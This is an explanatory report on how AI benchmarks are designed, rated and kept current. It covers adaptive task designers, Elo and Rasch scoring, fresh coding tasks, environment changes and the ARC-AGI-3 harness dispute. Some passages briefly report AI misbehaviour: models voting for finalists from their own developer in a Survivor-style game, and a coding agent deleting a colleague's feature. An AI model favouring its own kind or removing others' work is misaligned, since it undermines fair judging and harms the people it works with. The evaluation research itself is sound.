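A designer that tries to maximise regret, the best achievable reward minus the agent's reward, has no reason to wall off the exit of every maze, as it might if it only tried to lower the agent's score. If nobody can finish a maze, both rewards are 0, so the regret is 0. The regret is also 0 for a maze that the agent already solves perfectly. If the best possible reward is 9 and the agent earns 2, the regret is 7, and the designer will favour that maze. The agent trains to reduce its regret. If the designer and agent reach a point where neither can do better, the agent's worst regret over all possible levels is as small as any agent could make it.

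In practice nobody knows the best achievable reward for most levels. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret by subtracting the first agent's reward from the antagonist's. In a car-racing simulator, Jiang found that PAIRED's designer often exploited this estimate by producing simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. Generating tracks at random and keeping those with high estimated regret produced more demanding tracks that looked more like real circuits. To compare the methods, Jiang tested all the trained agents on a common set of mazes and tracks, including a model of the Nürburgring.

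*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model can also act as the designer. A person supplies a task generator with adjustable settings and a target, such as OpenAI's o4-mini succeeding on half the tasks. The designer proposes settings, the generator makes a small batch of tasks, and o4-mini attempts them. The designer then receives the result and proposes new settings. After ten rounds, the program keeps the settings that came closest to the target. The generators covered arithmetic puzzles, tracking objects on a grid, and customer service for a simulated airline, where the settings include the numbers of passengers, bags and actions in a request.

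Dsouza and colleagues set target success rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, then measured o4-mini's success on a larger batch of tasks made with the chosen settings. With GPT-5 as the designer, the average miss was 5.3 percentage points on the grid tasks, 9.0 on arithmetic and 13.2 on the airline tasks. A random search that reused promising settings missed by 8.4, 13.1 and 21.3 points, about one and a half times as much. Dsouza and colleagues report a larger improvement, two- to fourfold, over their baselines in general. They repeated each experiment only three times, and the margins of error overlap.

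This method can still reach a maximum difficulty, because the designer can only choose among the settings it receives. An airline request can involve at most six actions, so once a model handles the hardest combinations reliably, a person has to extend the generator. When Claude Opus 4.1 also invented the settings, the average miss on the easier targets rose to as much as 24.4 points, compared with 15.6 for settings that people devised.

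Tuning a test to one model can also bias comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each master six of ten kinds of task, A the first six and B the last six. Both average 60%. A designer that looks for A's failures will pick the last four kinds, on which A scores 0% and B scores 100%. Dsouza and colleagues tuned every test to o4-mini and then gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results on the airline tasks were similar across models, and the researchers interpret this as evidence that the tests measure general abilities. Coarse settings such as the number of passengers probably leave little room to exploit one model's quirks. A stronger check would be to repeat the search with each of the other models as the target and see whether the ranking changes.

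A designer may instead look for tasks that separate a whole group of models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who keep submitting the highest-rated models and testers who keep adding the questions that best separate them. Across 32 runs, both the models and the questions became concentrated on fewer skills. Models gained most by improving at whatever the questions already tested most often, and the questions that separated models best tested skills on which the models already differed. The simulation is much simpler than real model development, but it shows how a test can become better at ranking models while covering less of what they do.

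### Opponents and ratings

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, cites the rising strength of opponents as a reason why Google DeepMind uses games for testing. Since a game has no fixed list of right answers, the usual score is a rating that summarises who beat whom. In the Elo system, which chess players use, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

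P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A is 100 points ahead, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. With a 400-point lead, it is 91%. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent but uses a different scale. It gives each player a strength s = 10^(R/400), and A's chance of winning is s_A/(s_A + s_B). Adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change any prediction, so the tester has to fix the scale by convention. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for comparing language models, describes setting one model's rating to a constant such as 1000.

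In Game Arena's chess contest, each of 11 models played 40 games against every other, half with each colour. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave the models the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and a model lost if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished 392 rating points ahead of GPT-5.2, which implies that it would win about nine in ten games against GPT-5.2. The weakest models often needed more than ten retries in a game, so among them a higher rating may mainly reflect better tracking of the pieces. Forty games are also too few to tell which of two closely matched models is stronger. If one model wins 64% of them, the 95% margin of error is about ±15 percentage points.

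The other two contests show that a model's rating in one game is a poor guide to how it will do in another. In poker, each pair of ten models played 20,000 hands, and they played each sequence of cards twice, swapping seats to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won the most chips, while Gemini 3 Pro came eighth. Gemini 3 Pro was first again in Werewolf, where players have to work out which of them are secretly on the opposing side.

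In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) built a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group and vote one player out. The two survivors then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A model therefore has to avoid elimination without alienating the players who will later judge it. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and scored the models using Plackett–Luce, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to several players. Each player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all the players in the game.

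GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated strength of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equal. Under the formula, it would have a 48% chance of winning against six opponents of strength 1. Its lead over GPT-5.2 corresponds to about 104 Elo points, so it should finish ahead of GPT-5.2 about 64% of the time.

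Murphy accepts that even this test could saturate if models stop improving at the game and just trade wins. Another complication is that models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer than other models were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, and OpenAI made the four highest-ranked models. The scoring formula assumes that a model's strength stays the same whoever else is playing, but these votes suggest that a model may do better when more models from its developer are in the game.

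### When one ranking is not enough

A rating gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches whose result is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a real cycle among three Go programs, two of them versions of AlphaGo with different neural networks. It compares the results with the predictions of Elo and of an extended system that gives each player two more numbers to capture cyclic effects.

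| Chance that the first program wins | Actual | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) v. AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches. It can also fail without a cycle, because it assumes that rating differences can be added together. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, Elo predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, regardless of how often A actually beats C.

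When players beat each other in a cycle, their ratings depend on who enters. In a pool of one rock, one paper and ten scissors, rock wins ten of its eleven matches and paper wins only one, although paper beats rock. Balduzzi and colleagues propose weighting the opponents by the equilibrium of a game in which each side chooses a player to enter. Rock, paper and scissors then each count for a third, however many copies of scissors there are. Liu and colleagues extend this idea to a three-sided game in which two sides choose models and the third chooses questions. Game Arena uses a related method to score Werewolf.

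It is unclear how often cycles matter in practice. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that they occur in video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, but a simple order still seems to hold for many players. Some apparent cycles are noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found none among the eight models in the full set of 31,472 Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 games averaged about two. Even without a cycle, a ranking can hide lopsided results between particular models. GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model in the poker contest, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

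### Keeping something fixed

A relative rating stays the same when every model improves equally, and it can change even when no model improves. Game Arena's chess table sets DeepSeek V3.2's rating at zero. If that model were removed, Claude Haiku 4.5 would become the new zero point, and every other rating would drop by about 122 points even if the models played exactly as before.

Opponents that never change solve this problem, because if all the models improve, all their scores go up. Game Arena uses matches against Stockfish in this way, although Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates are less reliable for models outside the range of strengths at which they ran the engine. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each language model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, then scores it by its win rate against a roster that includes established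 programs written by people. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs, so scores can still rise a lot.

However, a fixed roster of opponents brings back the ceiling. By the Elo formula, a model 800 points above an opponent wins 99.0% of the time and one 900 points above wins 99.4%, so it would take thousands of games to tell the two models apart. The tester then has to add stronger opponents and work out how the new scores relate to the old ones.

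For tests with adjustable difficulty, the tester can report the hardest setting each model passed. If the tester adjusts the difficulty for each model until it succeeds half the time, every model scores 50%, so the tester has to compare the settings instead. One model might reach 50% on airline requests that take three actions, and another on requests that take five. This works only if the settings have a clear order of difficulty. It is hard to say, for example, whether five actions for one passenger are harder than three actions for three passengers. Levels from different environments are not comparable either, since level 8 in sorting has no particular relation to level 8 in Sudoku.

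The tester can also save a snapshot of an adaptive test on a given date, including its settings, seeds and opponents, and give it to every model. StarCraft programs are easier to keep as opponents than language models that run on a company's servers, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the retirement of old models makes long-term comparisons difficult. A snapshot is a static benchmark and will become less useful over time like any other, but until then it allows models to be compared on the same questions. *RLVE* adapted the training problems to each model, then tested all the models on the same 2,500 problems from held-out environments.

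## Renewing the tasks and keeping scores comparable

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had reached 97.0% by September 2026. OpenAI's audit had suggested that only about 84% was possible without inside knowledge. Models may have earned some of the extra points by remembering fixes, though they can also guess what a faulty test expects. Testers can avoid stale tasks by collecting new ones or by changing the environment around existing ones, but they then have to work out whether a change in score comes from the model or the test.

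### Tasks newer than the model

Programmers fix bugs in public code every day, and each fix has a date. SWE-rebench, a benchmark run by the company Nebius, automatically turns these fixes into tasks. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to bug reports. They kept those that fixed a single reported problem, included tests and changed no more than 15 files, which left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's documentation and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. A program ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix, and kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 went into the first version of the benchmark.

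Nebius runs every model itself, five times per task. Its leaderboard flags any score that includes tasks created before the model's release. This rule is cautious, because a model's training ends before its release. New tasks first came in small monthly batches, such as the 57 for February 2026. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes a move to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May. A newer version of the pipeline, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), has collected 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

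Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live works similarly. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) released 1,319 tasks based on problems reported since January 2024 and planned to add more every month. Both teams compared scores on their new tasks with scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Source of new tasks | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench-Live | 43.2% | 19.25% |
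| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | SWE-rebench | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SWE-rebench | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | SWE-rebench | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Both teams suspect that models had become too closely fitted to the old test. Leaked answers don't seem to be the whole explanation. If they were, models should also do worse on new tasks that appeared after their training than on new tasks that appeared before it, and there is little sign of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did about as well on problems reported in early 2025 as on those from 2024. Of 13 models on SWE-rebench, only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on tasks from March and April 2025 than on tasks from January, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. *FormulaCode* (2026), a regularly updated test of making programs run faster, also found no consistent change around models' training cutoffs.

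The answers to a famous benchmark may still leak more than ordinary code does, because people copy and discuss them. But the new tasks may also be harder or more often faulty. People screened SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas SWE-rebench relies on a language model that judged the fairness of tests correctly only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the description, which would lower every score. Agents also tend to do worse on larger repairs. On SWE-bench-Live, the best agent solved 48% of tasks whose original fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files.

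Zhang and colleagues provide further but weak evidence of overfitting. Their best agent solved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from repositories that SWE-bench had already used, and 18.89% of the 1,103 new tasks from other repositories. This difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Live events and markets

Some tests get their new content from the real world. A forecasting test can include a question about who will win next month's election, and a trading test can give an agent today's share prices. Nobody has to write new answers, and a model cannot have memorised them because they do not exist yet.

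The score, however, depends on what happens during the test. If a share index rises 5% in March and falls 5% in April, an agent that buys and holds the index will look skilful in March and incompetent in April. Testers can reduce this problem by running all the agents over the same days and comparing them with a simple strategy, such as holding the index.

### Changing the tools by program

Testers can also renew an environment by changing how it works. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, which makes successive versions of an online shop or an airline booking system. ProEvolve represents the system as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer's ID or an order number, and the edges include the tools that lead from one to another, such as one that takes a customer's ID and returns their orders. A language model proposes a change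 to the graph, and ProEvolve rewrites the data structures and tools to match, then tests the resulting code.

Each series has four versions. The first is the original system, and the second adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. The third adds shortcuts that replace several lookups with one, and the fourth removes some tools. ProEvolve produced 50 series for the shop, with 200 versions and 3,000 tasks in total, and five for the airline, with 20 versions and 300 tasks. About 96% of the shop versions and 87% of the airline versions had no detected bugs in their tools.

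The scores below are for the shop and show the share of steps the agent completed in each conversation, so they are not directly comparable with scores that count only finished tasks.

| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
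| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

All five models did worse with tools removed than with shortcuts added. GPT-5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per task after the removal, up from 8.1 in the original shop, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Giving models a record of their work in an earlier version often lowered their success, probably because the record described tools that had since changed.

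Li and colleagues interpret the differences between versions as measures of particular abilities, such as recovering from lost tools. But ProEvolve also draws new tasks for each version, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, even though the mix of easy, medium and hard tasks stays the same.

### Changing the rules during an episode

ProEvolve changes the environment between episodes, while *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a hidden rule without notice as the agent works. The agent handles a series of cases in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, choosing one of four responses that range from mild to strong. In a cybersecurity task, for instance, the best response might depend on the number of failed logins and the amount of data transferred, but not on the time of day. The agent can invent cases to see how much reward each response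 would earn.

Partway through the episode, a new factor replaces one that mattered, and another factor's effect reverses. For example, more failed logins might now call for a milder response. The agent no longer sees its earlier scored cases but still sees the rewards it earned on them, so a sudden fall in reward is a clue that something has changed.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 256 episodes, on a scale where random choices average 0% and perfect choices score 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 67.25%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.87%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.13%. Six models did clearly better than chance before the change, and their scores fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. By the end of the episode, their scores were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

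Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points, so the rule change explains only part of the models' difficulty. Letting agents keep their scored cases raised the score by 9.4 points, but forcing them to run more experiments lowered it by 2.0. Wang and colleagues infer that the models choose uninformative experiments, although they did not measure this directly. The 256 episodes are a fixed set, and a developer could train a model to expect a rule change in every episode. Testers would need to include episodes without a change to detect this.

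An agent that fails after a change might have failed without it. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by letting a coding agent work for a while, saving everything, and then continuing twice from the same point. One continuation proceeds normally, while in the other something relevant changes, such as the requirements or a colleague's code. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the normal continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones, and all 17 systems tested did worse after a change.

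Part of that drop comes from extra requirements. In one Django task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests but failed because it had deleted a feature that a colleague had added in the meantime, which a user would rightly object to. But for two of the 12 kinds of change, no system succeeded both with and without the change. When every system fails, the cause may be either overly strict checks or a real weakness.

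### The same model on harder tasks

If a model scores lower on a new set of tasks, the tasks may be harder. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, separates the two by giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. *Messier* (2026), which combines agents' results from many benchmarks, uses it in this form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

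P is the chance of success, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The Elo formula has the same form, with an opponent in place of the task.

When ability equals difficulty, P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the next set of tasks is one unit harder, the same model's chance of success falls to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. A model with one more unit of ability would score 50% on the harder tasks. Someone who compared only the two 50% scores would see no progress.

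A computer can estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a table of successes and failures. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* analysis did this with 134 systems and 500 tasks, using 80% of the 67,000 results to predict the rest. When comparing a success with a failure from the remaining results, the model gave the success a higher predicted probability 94% of the time. A single ability number therefore works well for these tasks, which are all Python repairs.

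The Rasch model may work less well when tasks call on different abilities, because it assumes that harder tasks lower every AI model's chance of success. Adding shortcuts to ProEvolve's shop raised GPT-5's score by 21 points and lowered Qwen3-235B's by 13, and no single change in difficulty could cause both changes.

### Linking old and new tests

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the Rasch model's predictions unchanged. If testers analyse two sets of tasks separately, the two scales therefore have no common zero. Testers have to link the scales using tasks or models that appear in both analyses.

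Suppose the old tasks all have difficulty 0, and a tester mixes some of them into a new test. A new model solves 73% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones. Its score on the old tasks implies an ability of 1, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 73%. Its score on the new tasks then implies a difficulty of 1 for those tasks.

Alternatively, the tester can run an old model on the new tasks. If nothing else has changed, a fall from 50% to 27% means that the new tasks are one unit harder. This is difficult in practice because different models can give different estimates. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026), Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% on the January tasks to 58.5% on the February tasks, and Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% to 57.4%. If all the tasks within a month are equally difficult, Kimi K2.5's scores imply that the February tasks were 0.84 units easier, while Kimi K2 Thinking's imply 0.55.

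However, Nebius had also changed the harness in February. It removed the 80-step limit, stopped giving models worked examples, and told them the names of functions that some tests would call. Readers cannot tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from the tasks and how much from these changes.

Changes in time limits can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work by typing commands. Two harnesses running GPT-5.4 scored 20 percentage points apart, but the gap disappeared when the agents had more time. The same project found problems in roughly 30% of the tasks in version 2.0 and repaired them in version 2.1, so scores on the two versions also need to be linked before they can be compared.

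Small batches add more uncertainty. On the February tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3%, with a reported standard error of 0.66 percentage points, which reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same 57 tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks is about √(0.653 × 0.347 / 57), or 6 points. This error matters a lot when comparing batches, but less when comparing models within a batch, because they all attempt the same tasks. Scoring many of the same models on both batches would help separate a change in difficulty from effects specific to particular models, but 63 of the leaderboard's 97 entries have no score for February.

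### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes the method. Epoch AI collects results in coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing, then uses item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, to estimate the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' abilities together. Even if an early model and a recent one have no benchmark in common, they can be compared through other models tested on both the older and the newer benchmarks.

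Two fixed points set the scale's zero and the size of its units. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If their estimated abilities were 1 and 3, for example, each unit of ability would equal 10 points, and a model with an ability of 3.5 would score 155.

*Messier* fitted a Rasch model to its own collection of results, which contains different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, and got a ranking that broadly agreed with Epoch AI's. The index's scores are harder to interpret than its ranking, since readers cannot tell from a score of 155 what a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with the research group METR's method, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The index can combine many more benchmarks because it does not need a human completion time for every task.

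*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, adapts Epoch AI's approach to make the numbers easier to interpret. It sets the score of one model, Kimi K2.7, to zero and makes ten points equal to one unit of ability. Each task's difficulty is the score at which an agent would pass half the time. If the Rasch formula held exactly, an agent ten points above a task's difficulty would pass about 73% of the time.

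### When the links leak

Old tasks can link tests only if testers keep using them, but the longer they do, the more likely the answers are to enter a model's training data. Suppose a new model has an ability of 0, and the old and new tasks all have a difficulty of 0. The model should score 50% on both, but it has memorised enough answers to score 73% on the old tasks. A tester who uses the old tasks as the link will conclude that the model's ability is 1 and, because it scores only 50% on the new tasks, that their difficulty is also 1. Every later model that scores 50% on the new tasks will then get credit for an extra unit of ability, even if it has never seen any of the answers.

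Testers can look for leaked answers by linking the same tests in several ways. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures how the price of AI services changes as their quality improves, connects older and newer models through ten benchmarks. It checks those benchmarks for problems and repeats the analysis with a different set of links. If only one set contains leaked answers, the two analyses should give different results. If both have leaked to a similar extent, the analyses may agree and both be wrong.

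Keeping the linking tasks secret is safer, and ARC-AGI-3 holds back tasks for scoring. SWE-bench-Live freezes two public subsets to keep its leaderboard comparisons fair, while continuing to add new tasks to the full collection. The frozen subsets are useful links, but they can leak like any other public benchmark. Using old models as links avoids this problem, provided the tester can still run exactly the same version.

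### Repeating a past run

New tasks can still be repeatable. SWE-bench-Live stores each repair task with the software it needs, built using only package versions that existed when the original code was written, so a researcher can run a new agent years later in almost the same conditions. SWE-Shift depends on this kind of control because it has to restore an unfinished episode exactly and continue it twice.

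Testers can't restore a live stock market or a busy website to an earlier state. If an agent fails there, they can't rerun it under the same conditions to find out whether it was unlucky, or give a newer agent exactly the same test. Recording what happened helps only in some cases. Recorded share prices are adequate if the agent's trades are too small to affect the market, but a recorded negotiation can't show how the other person would have answered a different offer. Recordings also become less useful with age, because the training data of a model built the following year may include which shares went up.

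## How quickly hard interactive benchmarks have been solved

Hidden tasks, new content and interaction should each keep a benchmark unsolved for longer. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, combines all three. The best AI model scored 0.5% on it that month. By early September another model had scored 99.9%, and 62.7% when the testers limited what it could remember between moves.

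### From coloured grids to games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, runs the test. The test's predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are static benchmarks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, remained hard for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. By the 2024 contest, the figure had reached 53.5%. Scores improved faster on ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning contest score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

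The foundation suspects that some models had trained on huge numbers of similar tasks, so it made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the published ones.

### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game with several levels. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help.

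The agent knows that it is playing a game and should try to win, but it has to find out what each key does, which shapes on the screen are objects and what ends the level. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the mechanics from earlier ones.

Developers in the foundation's studio designed the games by hand. They avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go", so that a player needs only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents. To keep the games novel, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Beyond the tutorial levels, pressing buttons at random was supposed to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

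The finished test has 135 games in three sets. The 25 public games show people what the test is like. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to score commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. The other 55 games are fully private and reserved for the foundation's contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics, so a score on one set is a poor guide to the score on another. The foundation released a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on every public game, much like the replay script that D'Oro and colleagues ran on desktop tasks. For that reason, it never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

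### What "humans can solve 100%" means

Ten members of the public tried each game, with no instructions and about 20 minutes to play. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. Otherwise the developer had to revise it. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that every game met this standard, but a typical person may still fail many of them. If each tester had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, at least two of the ten would finish it about 62% of the time. Many of the games were easier, and six or more testers completed them.

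### How the score works

An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. For each level, the foundation sets the human baseline at the median number of actions, counting only the testers who finished it. If an even number finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

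S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions.

Later levels count for more. In the foundation's example of a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

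Suppose an agent completes the first four of five levels and has efficiencies (h/a) of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, and the game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 5.5/15,

or about 37%. Completing four levels sets a limit of 10/15, or 67%, which this agent does not reach. A simple count of completed levels would have given it 80%.

The foundation describes the bonus for fast play inconsistently. The text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but the formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. Either way, the game's total score is capped, so the bonus can only make up for slow play elsewhere in the same game.

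To save money, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the score, since the agent could have earned at most 4% for that level.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The Decoder reported that the test's creators took these scores as a sign of how far AI systems were from human-like adaptability. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the semi-private record to 7.8%.

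The results for GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the semi-private games, one for each harness the testers used. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In this harness, the model can carry forward notes that it writes in its replies, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. These preserve the private reasoning and condense the conversation when it gets long.

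TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal puts its score with the standard harness at 70.3%, and reports results for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal doesn't say which set of games the three models played, but it was probably the semi-private set, since the official leaderboard excludes public-set scores.

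| Model | Games | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Probably semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December) | Probably semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
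| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December) | Probably semi-private | 81.2% | – |

An average score of 99.9% over 55 games could come from scoring 94.5% on one game and 100% on all the others.

At its highest reasoning setting, with the Provider Adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI models learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

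Records of Astra's play suggest that it was working out rules. It kept notes in a compact notation it invented for objects, coordinates and planned moves. In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and it wrote one to check its predictions against what it saw.

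### The dispute over memory

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the standard harness made the company's models look worse than they were, for two reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

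One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 screens in the conversation. People need about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game called vc33. A model that took as many actions would no longer have its first moves in the conversation by the time it finished the level.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with private reasoning preserved and with older messages summarised instead of deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its own products.

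One pattern in ARC Prize's later results for Astra fits OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With reasoning off, the model may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking would be private and lost after each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.0% and 96.7% at the two settings, so the gap shrank to 1.3 points.

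The foundation had reasons for keeping its harness simple. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes general aids from those made for the benchmark's games. A custom harness might contain strategies for the games, or tools that someone chose after playing them, so its score would partly measure the intelligence of the person who built it. General aids help with many kinds of work, and the foundation expects AI companies to build the best ones into their models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

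By this criterion, preserving a model's reasoning is a general aid, but the standard harness excluded it because the harness had to work the same way for every company's models.

The foundation also had experimental evidence against custom harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that success with engineered harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. However, the builders had seen neither game, so their harness did carry over to one of them. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could understand the screens and choose good moves in at least one game where its official score was zero.

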